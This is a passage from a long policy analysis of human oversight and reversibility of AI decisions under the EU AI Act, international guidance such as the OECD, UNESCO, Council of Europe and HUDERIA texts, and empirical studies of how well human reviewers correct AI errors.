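Article 60 of the AI Act lists conditions for tests on the public, the last of which, point (k), requires that the system's outputs be reversible. The 2026 regulation extends Article 60, including this condition, to products such as medical devices. It also adds Article 60a, under which member states may allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and some other products. Their rules for these tests must include points (d) to (j) of the Article 60 list, which cover oversight by qualified people but not reversibility.

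The omission is understandable, because nobody can reverse a test car's decision to brake after it has caused a rear-end collision. But lawmakers kept the reversal condition for tests where it is easiest to meet and left it optional where mistakes are most likely to have permanent physical effects. Member states can still require reversal where it is possible, such as when a test vehicle plans its route.

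### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop control must work or how a provider should test it. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such details, and the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them. A joint committee drafts each standard, with an annex that maps its requirements to articles of the Act. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping, and national standards bodies comment and vote. Systems that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers only once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal.

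The scope of the standard on human oversight has changed several times. An early version covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). In March 2026, the institute listed a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By August, Part 3 covered only human oversight. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that Part 1 now covers only logging.

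DIN, the German standards body, published the new Part 3 as a draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The comment period closed less than 14 months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. In that time the committee has to address the comments and finish the text, and the Commission has to decide whether to cite it. Companies then need time to apply it.

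According to the draft's list of contents, which DIN also publishes, the provider starts with risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe". This presumably means comparing the time a supervisor needs with the time the system allows. Another clause covers cases where people can't technically intervene in real time, such as emergency braking.

The draft then sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Human approval before each output appears only in the part on remote biometric identification, which has one clause on preventing unreviewed identifications and another on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. This follows the Act closely.

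The standard has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. This makes it harder for a provider to present a way to ignore an output as a way to reverse it. No heading mentions a return to an earlier version, so the standard seems unlikely to restore Parliament's 2020 clause.

Two other parts address weaknesses in the Act. One covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 requires only that supervisors be able to remain aware of it. The other sets conditions on the measures a provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the remaining risk. Depending on the final wording, these conditions could stop a software company from supplying an unsafe hiring tool and telling recruiters to check everything.

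The oversight standard also relies on other standards in the series. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished its draft on risk management only in December 2025 and that this draft still had to go through public enquiry.

DIN sells the draft standard on human oversight from €105.20. That is a small sum for a software company, but a rejected applicant who wants to know what counts as a proper override might reasonably expect to read the rules for free. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the ruling helps only once a draft has become a harmonised standard.

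### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The 2026 regulation added Article 26 to the guidelines' scope, so they must cover what deployers do as well as what providers build.

So far the European Commission has concentrated on defining which systems are high-risk. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission released draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for these systems and on the duties of providers and deployers.

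Some national authorities have issued advice without waiting for the European standards. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to give companies practical help until the standards are ready. The December 2025 version refers readers to the combined draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which the standards bodies have since split up. The agency planned to update its advice once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus.

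## Reversal and oversight in international guidance

Countries far beyond the EU have accepted texts on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO and the Council of Europe. All three texts cover human oversight and remedying harm caused by AI, but only UNESCO asks for a human decision on the grounds that an effect can't be undone.

### The OECD: override, repair or decommission

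The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. It asked everyone who develops or runs AI to have safeguards suited to the context, such as a capacity for human determination, but did not ask that anyone be able to stop or repair a system.

The OECD added a provision on overriding AI systems to its AI principles on 3 May 2024. Under principle 1.4 of the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), there should be mechanisms, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, compared the old and revised versions and counted this as one of three new provisions; the other two concern misinformation. The OECD also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and extended the safeguards to cover misuse.

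Suppose a city uses an AI system to assign children to schools, and the system sends a pupil to one 15 kilometres from home. An official can override the assignment before term starts. If the system misread addresses, technicians can repair it, or the city can decommission it and assign places by hand. These measures don't help a child who has already spent half a year at the wrong school, because the OECD clause deals with repairing systems. The OECD also asks that the people affected receive information that enables them to challenge an output, but it doesn't specify who must answer the challenge or what should happen if it succeeds.

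The OECD also joins the three powers with "and/or", so a company whose only control is an off switch could argue that it complies. The clause does not require a person to use these powers either. The OECD describes them as working "by human interaction" in its list of the changes, which appears in the background to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, but the clause's wording would allow one AI system to shut down another.

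OECD recommendations are political commitments without legal force. The organisation reviews how governments carry them out, and one review led to the 2024 revision. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed the principles, including the EU. The G20 based its own AI principles on the OECD's in June 2019, so they do not include the override clause, which the OECD added nearly five years later.

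### UNESCO: a final human determination

In November 2021, all 193 member states adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). Under its provisions on human oversight and determination, states should ensure that a person or an existing legal entity is always responsible for an AI system. The word "existing" leaves little room for the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament had suggested in 2017. People may choose to hand over control in limited contexts because a system works better, but that choice must remain theirs. As a rule, they should not hand over decisions about life and death.

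The rule on irreversibility comes earlier, under the principle of proportionality and doing no harm. When a decision is understood to have an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or may involve life and death, "final human determination should apply".

For example, a hospital might use AI to choose which patient receives a donated kidney. The choice can't be reversed after the transplant, so under UNESCO's rule a doctor should make it. If Article 14 of the AI Act applied, it would require only that someone be able to oversee the system.

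The rule is harder to apply when there is no time. An implanted defibrillator that uses AI to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm has to deliver a shock within seconds, and if it waits for a doctor, the patient may die. The doctor could be said to have made the final determination when they implanted the device and set its limits. The rule is probably best read as allowing such a general decision in advance only where a decision in the individual case would come too late. Otherwise, a hospital director could claim that approving the kidney system once settled every later choice. A donated kidney keeps for many hours, so the doctor has time to decide.

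UNESCO also doesn't explain how hard an effect must be to reverse before a human must decide. A rejected job applicant usually can't get the job once someone else has started, so a strict reading would require a human to decide on every rejection. Recruiters might soon approve rejections without reading them.

Under separate provisions, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. States should also investigate and redress harm caused by AI. These provisions apply whether or not the effect is reversible.

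States apply the Recommendation voluntarily. To help them, UNESCO runs readiness assessments that cover a country's laws, society and culture, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure. Such an assessment can show that a country lacks a law on human review, but not whether the doctors in a particular hospital actually make the final decision. For individual systems, UNESCO recommends a separate ethical impact assessment.

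### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is the only one of these texts designed to bind states.

Article 8 obliges each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that fit the context and the risk. Oversight here covers more than human monitoring of a system. In the accompanying explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists audits, supervisory authorities and technical standards as examples, and only encourages states to include human oversight.

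Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies when the use of AI violates human rights. People must receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, and they must be able to complain to an authority. According to the explanatory report, an effective remedy must be able to directly remedy the situation. But Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a state's international obligations already do. It also covers only human rights violations, so a child sent to the wrong school may have no claim under it.

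Under Article 16, states must have measures to assess the severity and probability of harm and to ensure that adverse impacts are "adequately addressed". They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they find incompatible with human rights. The treaty excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so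 its ratification doesn't count towards those three. The treaty takes effect only after a further three months, so it can't enter into force before 2027.

Even then, the treaty will probably change little for companies in the EU. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, whose oversight duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine chose unspecified "other appropriate measures".

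Britain has signed the treaty, but ratifying it would probably not bring HMRC's travel-data programme within its scope, because the treaty defines AI much as the AI Act does. Its explanatory report distinguishes AI systems from simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people.

### The right that negotiators removed

Early drafts of the treaty went further, as *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* (Amoroso, 2026) shows. The first draft, from June 2022, included a right to human review of any decision that AI took or substantially informed, if it could affect a person's human rights or legal interests. By July 2023, the list of safeguards no longer included that right, though the draft still required states, where appropriate, to give people the option of dealing with a human. By December, the draft had dropped that requirement too. A bracketed reference to the importance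 of human review remained, but the negotiators deleted it in the final reading.

The negotiators met in private, so the public record doesn't show who wanted the deletions. Amoroso cites reports that states outside the Council of Europe, above all the United States, opposed binding language on human involvement. Critics saw the concession as a way to get those states to sign. In April 2024 the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for a reference to human review in Article 15, which deals with procedural safeguards, but did not get one.

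Human oversight remains in the explanatory report, which states that where AI takes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight". This can mean review before or after the decision. However, the report's first page states that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Amoroso concludes that the drafters preferred human oversight as a safeguard but did not make it mandatory.

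Amoroso then argues that states may owe people human oversight anyway. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to reduce foreseeable risks to people's rights, and AI creates such risks because it detects statistical patterns without understanding what its inputs and outputs mean. People make different mistakes from AI, so they can catch many of its errors.

This depends on whether people catch the mistakes, which is an empirical question. States that deliberately removed a right from one treaty will also resist a court that derives it from another. Amoroso's best reply is that the duty to reduce risks is older than the AI treaty and doesn't depend on it. That reply carries weight with European governments, but Canada, Japan and the United States are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

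### How HUDERIA measures reversibility

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence doesn't mention reversibility, but its explanatory report lists it among the factors states should consider when assessing risks. The Council of Europe has since included reversibility in HUDERIA, its method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

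In the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the severity of a harm has three components:

- Scale: how serious the harm is.
- Scope: how many people it affects and for how long.
- Reversibility: how far it is possible to restore people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.

The assessor rates probability separately. In this assessment, reversibility depends on the person affected as well as the harm. A family that goes two months without a benefit can recover if it has savings, but may otherwise lose its home.

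HUDERIA starts with an analysis of the system's context, which determines how much further work is worthwhile. The organisation can then consult affected people, carry out a detailed assessment and write a mitigation plan. It should repeat the review as the system or its surroundings change. The Council of Europe describes HUDERIA as non-binding guidance that is not an aid to interpreting its AI treaty.

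### One case through the method

In this invented example, a city provides home help to 8,000 older people. It wants an AI tool to interview them by telephone and recommend how many hours of help each should receive.

The city begins by asking whether it needs AI at all, which the Council of Europe calls a "zero question". Another zero question is whether an existing process would do the job better. Here, a nurse's questionnaire might be just as accurate. Suppose the city finds that nurses can't visit everyone each year, so it continues considering AI.

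The city then looks for conditions that make harm more likely. The people affected are frail, and some have trouble with telephone interviews. Social workers will approve the recommendations, but the Council of Europe warns that oversight can become "illusory" if staff rely too heavily on a system's output. The city should therefore find out how much time social workers would have for each case. Because the risks are significant, it also consults older people and their families. They point out that someone with a daughter next door can manage after a missed visit, but someone living alone may not.

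In the detailed assessment, the city rates three possible harms from 1 (low) to 3 (high). It scores reversibility as difficulty of reversal, so a higher number is always worse.

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of reversal | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool cuts cleaning help that people need | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The tool underestimates the needs of people who speak the local language poorly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
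| The tool ends visits to give medication, and someone becomes seriously ill | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

HUDERIA doesn't prescribe a way to combine the ratings, and the ranking of the harms depends on the method. If the city adds the three components of severity and multiplies the sum by probability, cleaning comes first with 15 points, language second with 12 and medication last with 7. If it multiplies all four ratings, language comes first with 16 and the other two tie at 9. If it ranks the harms by severity alone, medication comes first.

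The first formula is a poor choice because it lets many small, easily corrected mistakes outweigh a possible death. The Council of Europe suggests taking account of grave harms to a few people as well as lesser harms to many, and permits rules instead of scores. The city could adopt a rule to deal first with any harm rated 3 for both scale and difficulty of reversal, however unlikely.

HUDERIA ranks the options for the mitigation plan from best to worst: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The city can avoid the medication harm by not letting the tool reduce those visits. It can mitigate the language problem by offering interviews in other languages and having a social worker visit anyone whose answers were very short. Restoring cleaning hours quickly when someone complains may be enough. The city should keep compensation for cases where nothing else works.

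According to HUDERIA, one reason to deal with a harm early is that delay would make it harder to reverse. A missed dose may be harmless at first but become dangerous within days, so complaints about medication should go to someone who can restore the visits the same day.

### Which text drew on which

Similar wording doesn't prove that one body borrowed from another, but the Council of Europe's documents name some of their sources. The explanatory report lists the OECD principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the AI Act among the texts the drafters took into account. The drafters took the treaty's definition of an AI system from the OECD's revised version of November 2023, partly so that different countries' laws would use the same terms.

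The treaty's explanatory report also borrows from the AI Act. It calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and for human overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Recital 73 of the Act contains nearly the same sentence, which the European Commission had already used in its 2021 proposal. The sentence accompanies a binding article on human oversight in the Act, but the negotiators had removed human review from the corresponding article of the treaty.

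HUDERIA uses reversibility to measure how lasting a harm is. This idea seems to have entered AI policy separately from the engineering idea, found in the European Parliament's 2017 robotics code, that actions should be possible to undo. For its definition of severity, the Council of Europe cites the treaty, the UN human rights office and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It doesn't cite the robotics code, which is also missing from the explanatory report's list.

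### What irreversibility triggers

An effect that can't be undone could require a human to decide, raise the system's risk rating, or create a duty to repair the damage.

| Text | Human decision | Higher risk rating | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | No | No | No; asks that people can repair the system |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Yes, as a recommendation | No fixed rating | Asks for redress whether or not the harm is reversible |
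| Council of Europe treaty | No | Only in the explanatory report | Remedies for human rights violations, reversible or not |
| HUDERIA | No | Yes, as part of severity | No duty; prefers restoring to compensating |
| AI Act | No | Yes, when the Commission reviews the high-risk list | No |

No text in the table imposes a duty to repair harm because it is irreversible, which makes sense because irreversible harm is the hardest to repair. But irreversibility can change the form of the remedy. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform that can't rectify a decision must pay compensation instead.

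A higher risk rating helps if it leads someone to act before harm occurs. Under the AI Act, a higher rating can do this because adding a use to the high-risk list creates binding duties, but the Commission adds whole categories of use rather than individual decisions. HUDERIA allows finer distinctions, such as between medication visits and cleaning, but an organisation can complete the assessment and ignore the result.

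UNESCO's rule applies just before an irreversible decision, when it is most useful, but it ignores the harm that waiting for a human can cause. A person waiting for home help after leaving hospital may suffer permanent harm because a social worker hasn't yet looked at the file. The rule would be safer if it accounted for such delays and let a system grant urgent help immediately, while a human decided on any refusal or cut.

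HUDERIA could supply the threshold that UNESCO's rule lacks. The city could rate how difficult the possible harm from each change would be to reverse, require a social worker to decide in person on any change rated 3, and let the tool adjust cleaning hours by itself. If 200 of the 8,000 people needed such a decision each year and each decision took two hours, the work would total 400 hours, about a quarter of one full-time job. Spending two hours on each of the 8,000 cases would take 16,000 hours, roughly ten full-time jobs.

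## How well human supervisors catch and correct errors

People who check an AI system's output miss some mistakes and overrule some correct results, so they can leave more errors than the system would have made alone. Giving the hardest cases to a social worker therefore helps only if the social worker removes more errors than they add.

### When review reduces errors

In a hypothetical case, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A supervisor reviews them all and corrects 30 of the 50 errors (60%), leaving 20. The supervisor also wrongly overrides 38 of the 950 correct outputs (4%), so the total number of errors rises from 50 to 58 after review.

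There are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides introduces many errors.

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs the supervisor corrects, and f the share of correct outputs the supervisor spoils. After review, the share of wrong outputs is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f. Review therefore reduces errors only if pd is greater than (1 − p)f, which is the same as d/f being greater than (1 − p)/p. In the example, d/f is 15 and (1 − p)/p is 19, so review adds errors.

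The same supervisor can help with a poor system and do harm with a good one:

| Wrong before review, per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 20 | 12 | 39 | 47 |

This supervisor corrects as many errors as they introduce when the system gets 6.25% of outputs wrong. If an organisation improves its system beyond that point and leaves the review unchanged, the review will add more errors than it removes. In practice, the supervisor's rates of correct and mistaken overrides would probably change too, because people who see fewer errors tend to check less carefully and override less often.

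Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. Suppose each of the 50 wrong outputs refuses a family €600 it is owed, while each mistaken override pays somebody €100 too much. The supervisor then prevents €18,000 of wrongful refusals at a cost of €3,800, so the office should keep the review even though the number of errors has gone up. The definition of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues use allows for such differences in severity.

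### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested how professionals respond to AI advice that may be discriminatory. The experiment combined real performance data with invented jobs and loans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

In February 2023, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for work. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" kind used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" kind left out the last two.

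That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw advice from a fair system and 477 saw advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the people with generic advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

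Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. With the fair system, this difference disappeared. The generic system, which gave men higher grades, led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. The warning about discrimination did not stop people's choices from shifting towards the advice.

Yet the professionals often went against the advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the system graded that applicant well above the other. Choosing at random would have given 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, and most would have earned more by always following either system's recommendations.

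The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. These professionals overrode the systems often but not selectively. Their own preferences for men or women, and for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices about equally whether they used the fair system, the generic system or no system.

The experiment is strong evidence against the assumption that discrimination stops once a human makes the final decision, but weaker evidence about trained supervisors whose job is to look for discrimination. The professionals in the experiment did not have that job, and their pay rewarded them for picking strong performers, however they did it. The generic system was also more accurate, at about 91% against 85% for the fair one, though the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants. A professional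 who followed the generic advice may have been paying close attention and wanted the better prediction.

Interviews with 13 of the participants point to a different obstacle. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. A supervisor with this attitude might notice that a hiring tool disadvantages women and still not intervene if the employer seems content with the results.

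### When a person adds something

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

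The researchers in that study combined separate diagnoses. If a doctor instead reads the AI system's answer before deciding whether to accept it, the answer may steer the doctor towards the same mistake. An employer who wants to benefit from people and the system making different errors should therefore have people record their own judgement before they see the system's. This takes time, and may remove most of the saving that led the employer to buy the system.

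A person's skill relative to the system matters as well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks. In two of them the AI system was right 73% of the time:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
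| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Putting people in charge of the final answer raised errors from 270 to 310 per 1,000 hotel reviews, but cut them from 270 to 100 per 1,000 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

The accuracy figures alone don't show how many of the AI system's errors people caught. If the hotel reviewers corrected 30% of its 270 errors, for example, they fixed 81 but must also have changed 121 correct answers to wrong ones, since they finished with 310 errors. A company that looked only at the 81 corrections would think its reviewers were doing well.

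Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI system, adding the system's advice improved their performance by 0.46. When the system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the system alone.

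The first of these averages is somewhat encouraging for a welfare office that now relies on officials alone and wants to give them AI advice. The last is worrying for an office that already has an accurate system and wants to add a human reviewer. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so the second situation is probably more common now.

A better AI system can improve the combined result even when human reviewers make that result worse than the AI system's own. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues measured is relative to the AI system alone. If a system's accuracy improves from 73% to 95% and its reviewers bring that down to 90%, the public is still better served than before, although the employer would do better still without that kind of review.

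The pooled results also varied widely between experiments, and most came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, so they don't measure everything a supervisor does. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and achieving better results than either the person or the system could alone. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require the third. A supervisor who is poor at judging single hotel reviews might still switch off the system after noticing that it has rejected every review since noon.

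### Agreement with what people already think

An older experiment helps to explain why people often override the wrong recommendations. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust.

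An officer who works this way will overrule the system whenever the two disagree, whichever of them is right. The rates d and f then both depend on how good the officer's intuition is, and the system can't correct the officer's prejudices.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023, cited in Gaudeul et al.) tested for automation bias in the Netherlands using predictions about teachers' performance. Participants received a prediction that contradicted other evidence they had. Some believed it came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants relied on the algorithm no more than on the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, however, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

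Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and again found no automation bias, but they found no ethnic difference either. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers thought the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, awareness of such failures can reduce bias, at least while the memory is fresh.

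### Automation bias and Article 14(4)(b)

The AI Act also relies on awareness. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its supervisors "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act's clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, although the professionals in Italy and Germany had the opposite problem of trusting AI too little. The clause was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The European Parliament explained the concern more fully in an opinion, citing experiments and warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement.

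Psychologists mostly explain automation bias as a failure of attention. A tired radiologist, for instance, may look at the areas of a scan that the software has marked and skim the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness as one factor, along with the person's conscientiousness, training, workload and accountability, the difficulty of the task, the design of the screen and the influence of colleagues.

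The provider controls only some of these causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital sets the radiologist's hours. Article 14(4)(b) places its duty on the provider, and Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent and trained supervisors, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

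Laux and Ruschemeier think that adding a warning to the manual would not be enough to meet a provider's duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A warning that changes nobody's behaviour would not meet that requirement. They also think that measures that work too well may lead supervisors to reject good outputs.

In the invented case of 1,000 outputs, suppose a training course makes the supervisor more suspicious, so that they correct 70% of wrong outputs instead of 60% but override 6% of correct ones instead of 4%. That leaves 15 of the original errors and adds 57 new ones, so the total rises from 58 to 72 even though the course reduced automation bias.

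A provider may still prefer supervisors who distrust its system. The Act mentions the risk of relying on a system too much but not the risk of relying on it too little, so a provider that encourages overrides looks compliant, even though the extra mistakes harm its customers and the people those customers make decisions about.

Enforcement will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision can't prove that a supervisor relied too much on the machine, since a careful person might have made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or look at timestamps for signs of inattention. If a recruiter approved 300 rejections at two-second intervals, for example, the timestamps would be strong evidence of inattention.

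### Polish job centres

Researchers can know which outputs are wrong in an experiment, but rarely in a working public service, where the main evidence is often how frequently staff change the result.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. According to GISWatch, a digital rights publication, staff interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. Because the software used a fixed scoring rule, it would probably fall outside the AI Act.

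According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of unemployed people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. People with the third profile had the least chance of getting help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to receive the third profile.

Staff could change a profile, but the figure usually quoted is that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Yet AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

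The rules are a likely reason for this gap between opinion and practice. HIIG notes that they made it hard to change a person's category. The people affected couldn't easily correct errors either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe a system that deprived them of a right of appeal. Many complained under general administrative law instead.

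*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on these caseworkers into policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. The rule about changing profiles is a policy influence. A better screen would have done little to help caseworkers whom the rules discouraged from using it.

### What an override rate can show

It is tempting to read a rate below 1% as proof that staff merely rubber-stamped the results. But the override rate is pd + (1 − p)f, which mixes good overrides with bad ones and depends on how often the system is wrong. Three invented offices, each with 1,000 outputs and 10 overrides, could have very different results:

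| Office | Wrong before review | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

An override rate alone doesn't show how well supervisors catch and correct errors. Three offices could all have a rate of 1% even if one has perfect supervisors, another has nearly useless ones, and the third would be better off without any. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court considered whether human involvement was only symbolic, and a low override rate alone wouldn't show that it was.

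Supervisors can't have corrected more outputs than they changed, so the override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors they corrected. If an independent check had shown that 5% of Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed fewer than 1% would have corrected less than a fifth of the errors. The rate is also useful for comparisons. If one clerk overrides ten times as often as colleagues with similar cases, or if overrides halve after a new manager arrives, somebody should find out why.

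Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that affects how much protection she receives. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases.

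Under the rules at that time, officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the remaining 5% were all increases in protection. This restriction seems sensible, because wrongly lowering the level could lead to a death, whereas wrongly raising it wastes police time. Officers may have left the other 95% unchanged because the software seldom underestimated the danger, or because they were busy and seldom questioned it. To find out, an investigator would need to check what happened to the women in those cases afterwards, and even that check would be imperfect because police protection itself prevents some attacks.

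### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, which gave researchers a rare chance to separate good overrides from bad ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores and, in a 2020 paper, compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

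Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had other information that could give them reason to doubt the score.

That is probably the main difference from the hotel reviews, where people had only the text the AI system had already analysed. It may also explain why a recruiter who sees only a score and a generated summary would struggle to catch errors.

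The finding is limited because a "correct" score here means the one the software should have displayed, which may not reflect whether a child was in danger. The errors also came from a malfunction, so some may have looked odd. Staff might find it harder to notice a score that is wrong because of biased data, especially if they share the bias.

### False reassurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, the policies legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

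Suppose a city considers a tool that predicts which parents will neglect their children, and critics object that its data reflects past discrimination. The city replies that a social worker will make every final decision. The objection to the data still stands, but the discussion moves on to the social worker's training, and the city buys the tool.

Wilson and colleagues call the misuse of such assurances "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They advise anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. They also point out that the law can reward vague claims. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company would have gained from saying that its system involved one.

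Green's criticism is most convincing when officials use oversight to justify adopting a system they would otherwise reject. It is less convincing as a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, because the Allegheny staff did resist faulty scores and the professionals in Italy and Germany often overrode advice, though not very well. Removing the supervisor would also leave the flawed system in place with nobody able to stop it.

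### Misplaced blame

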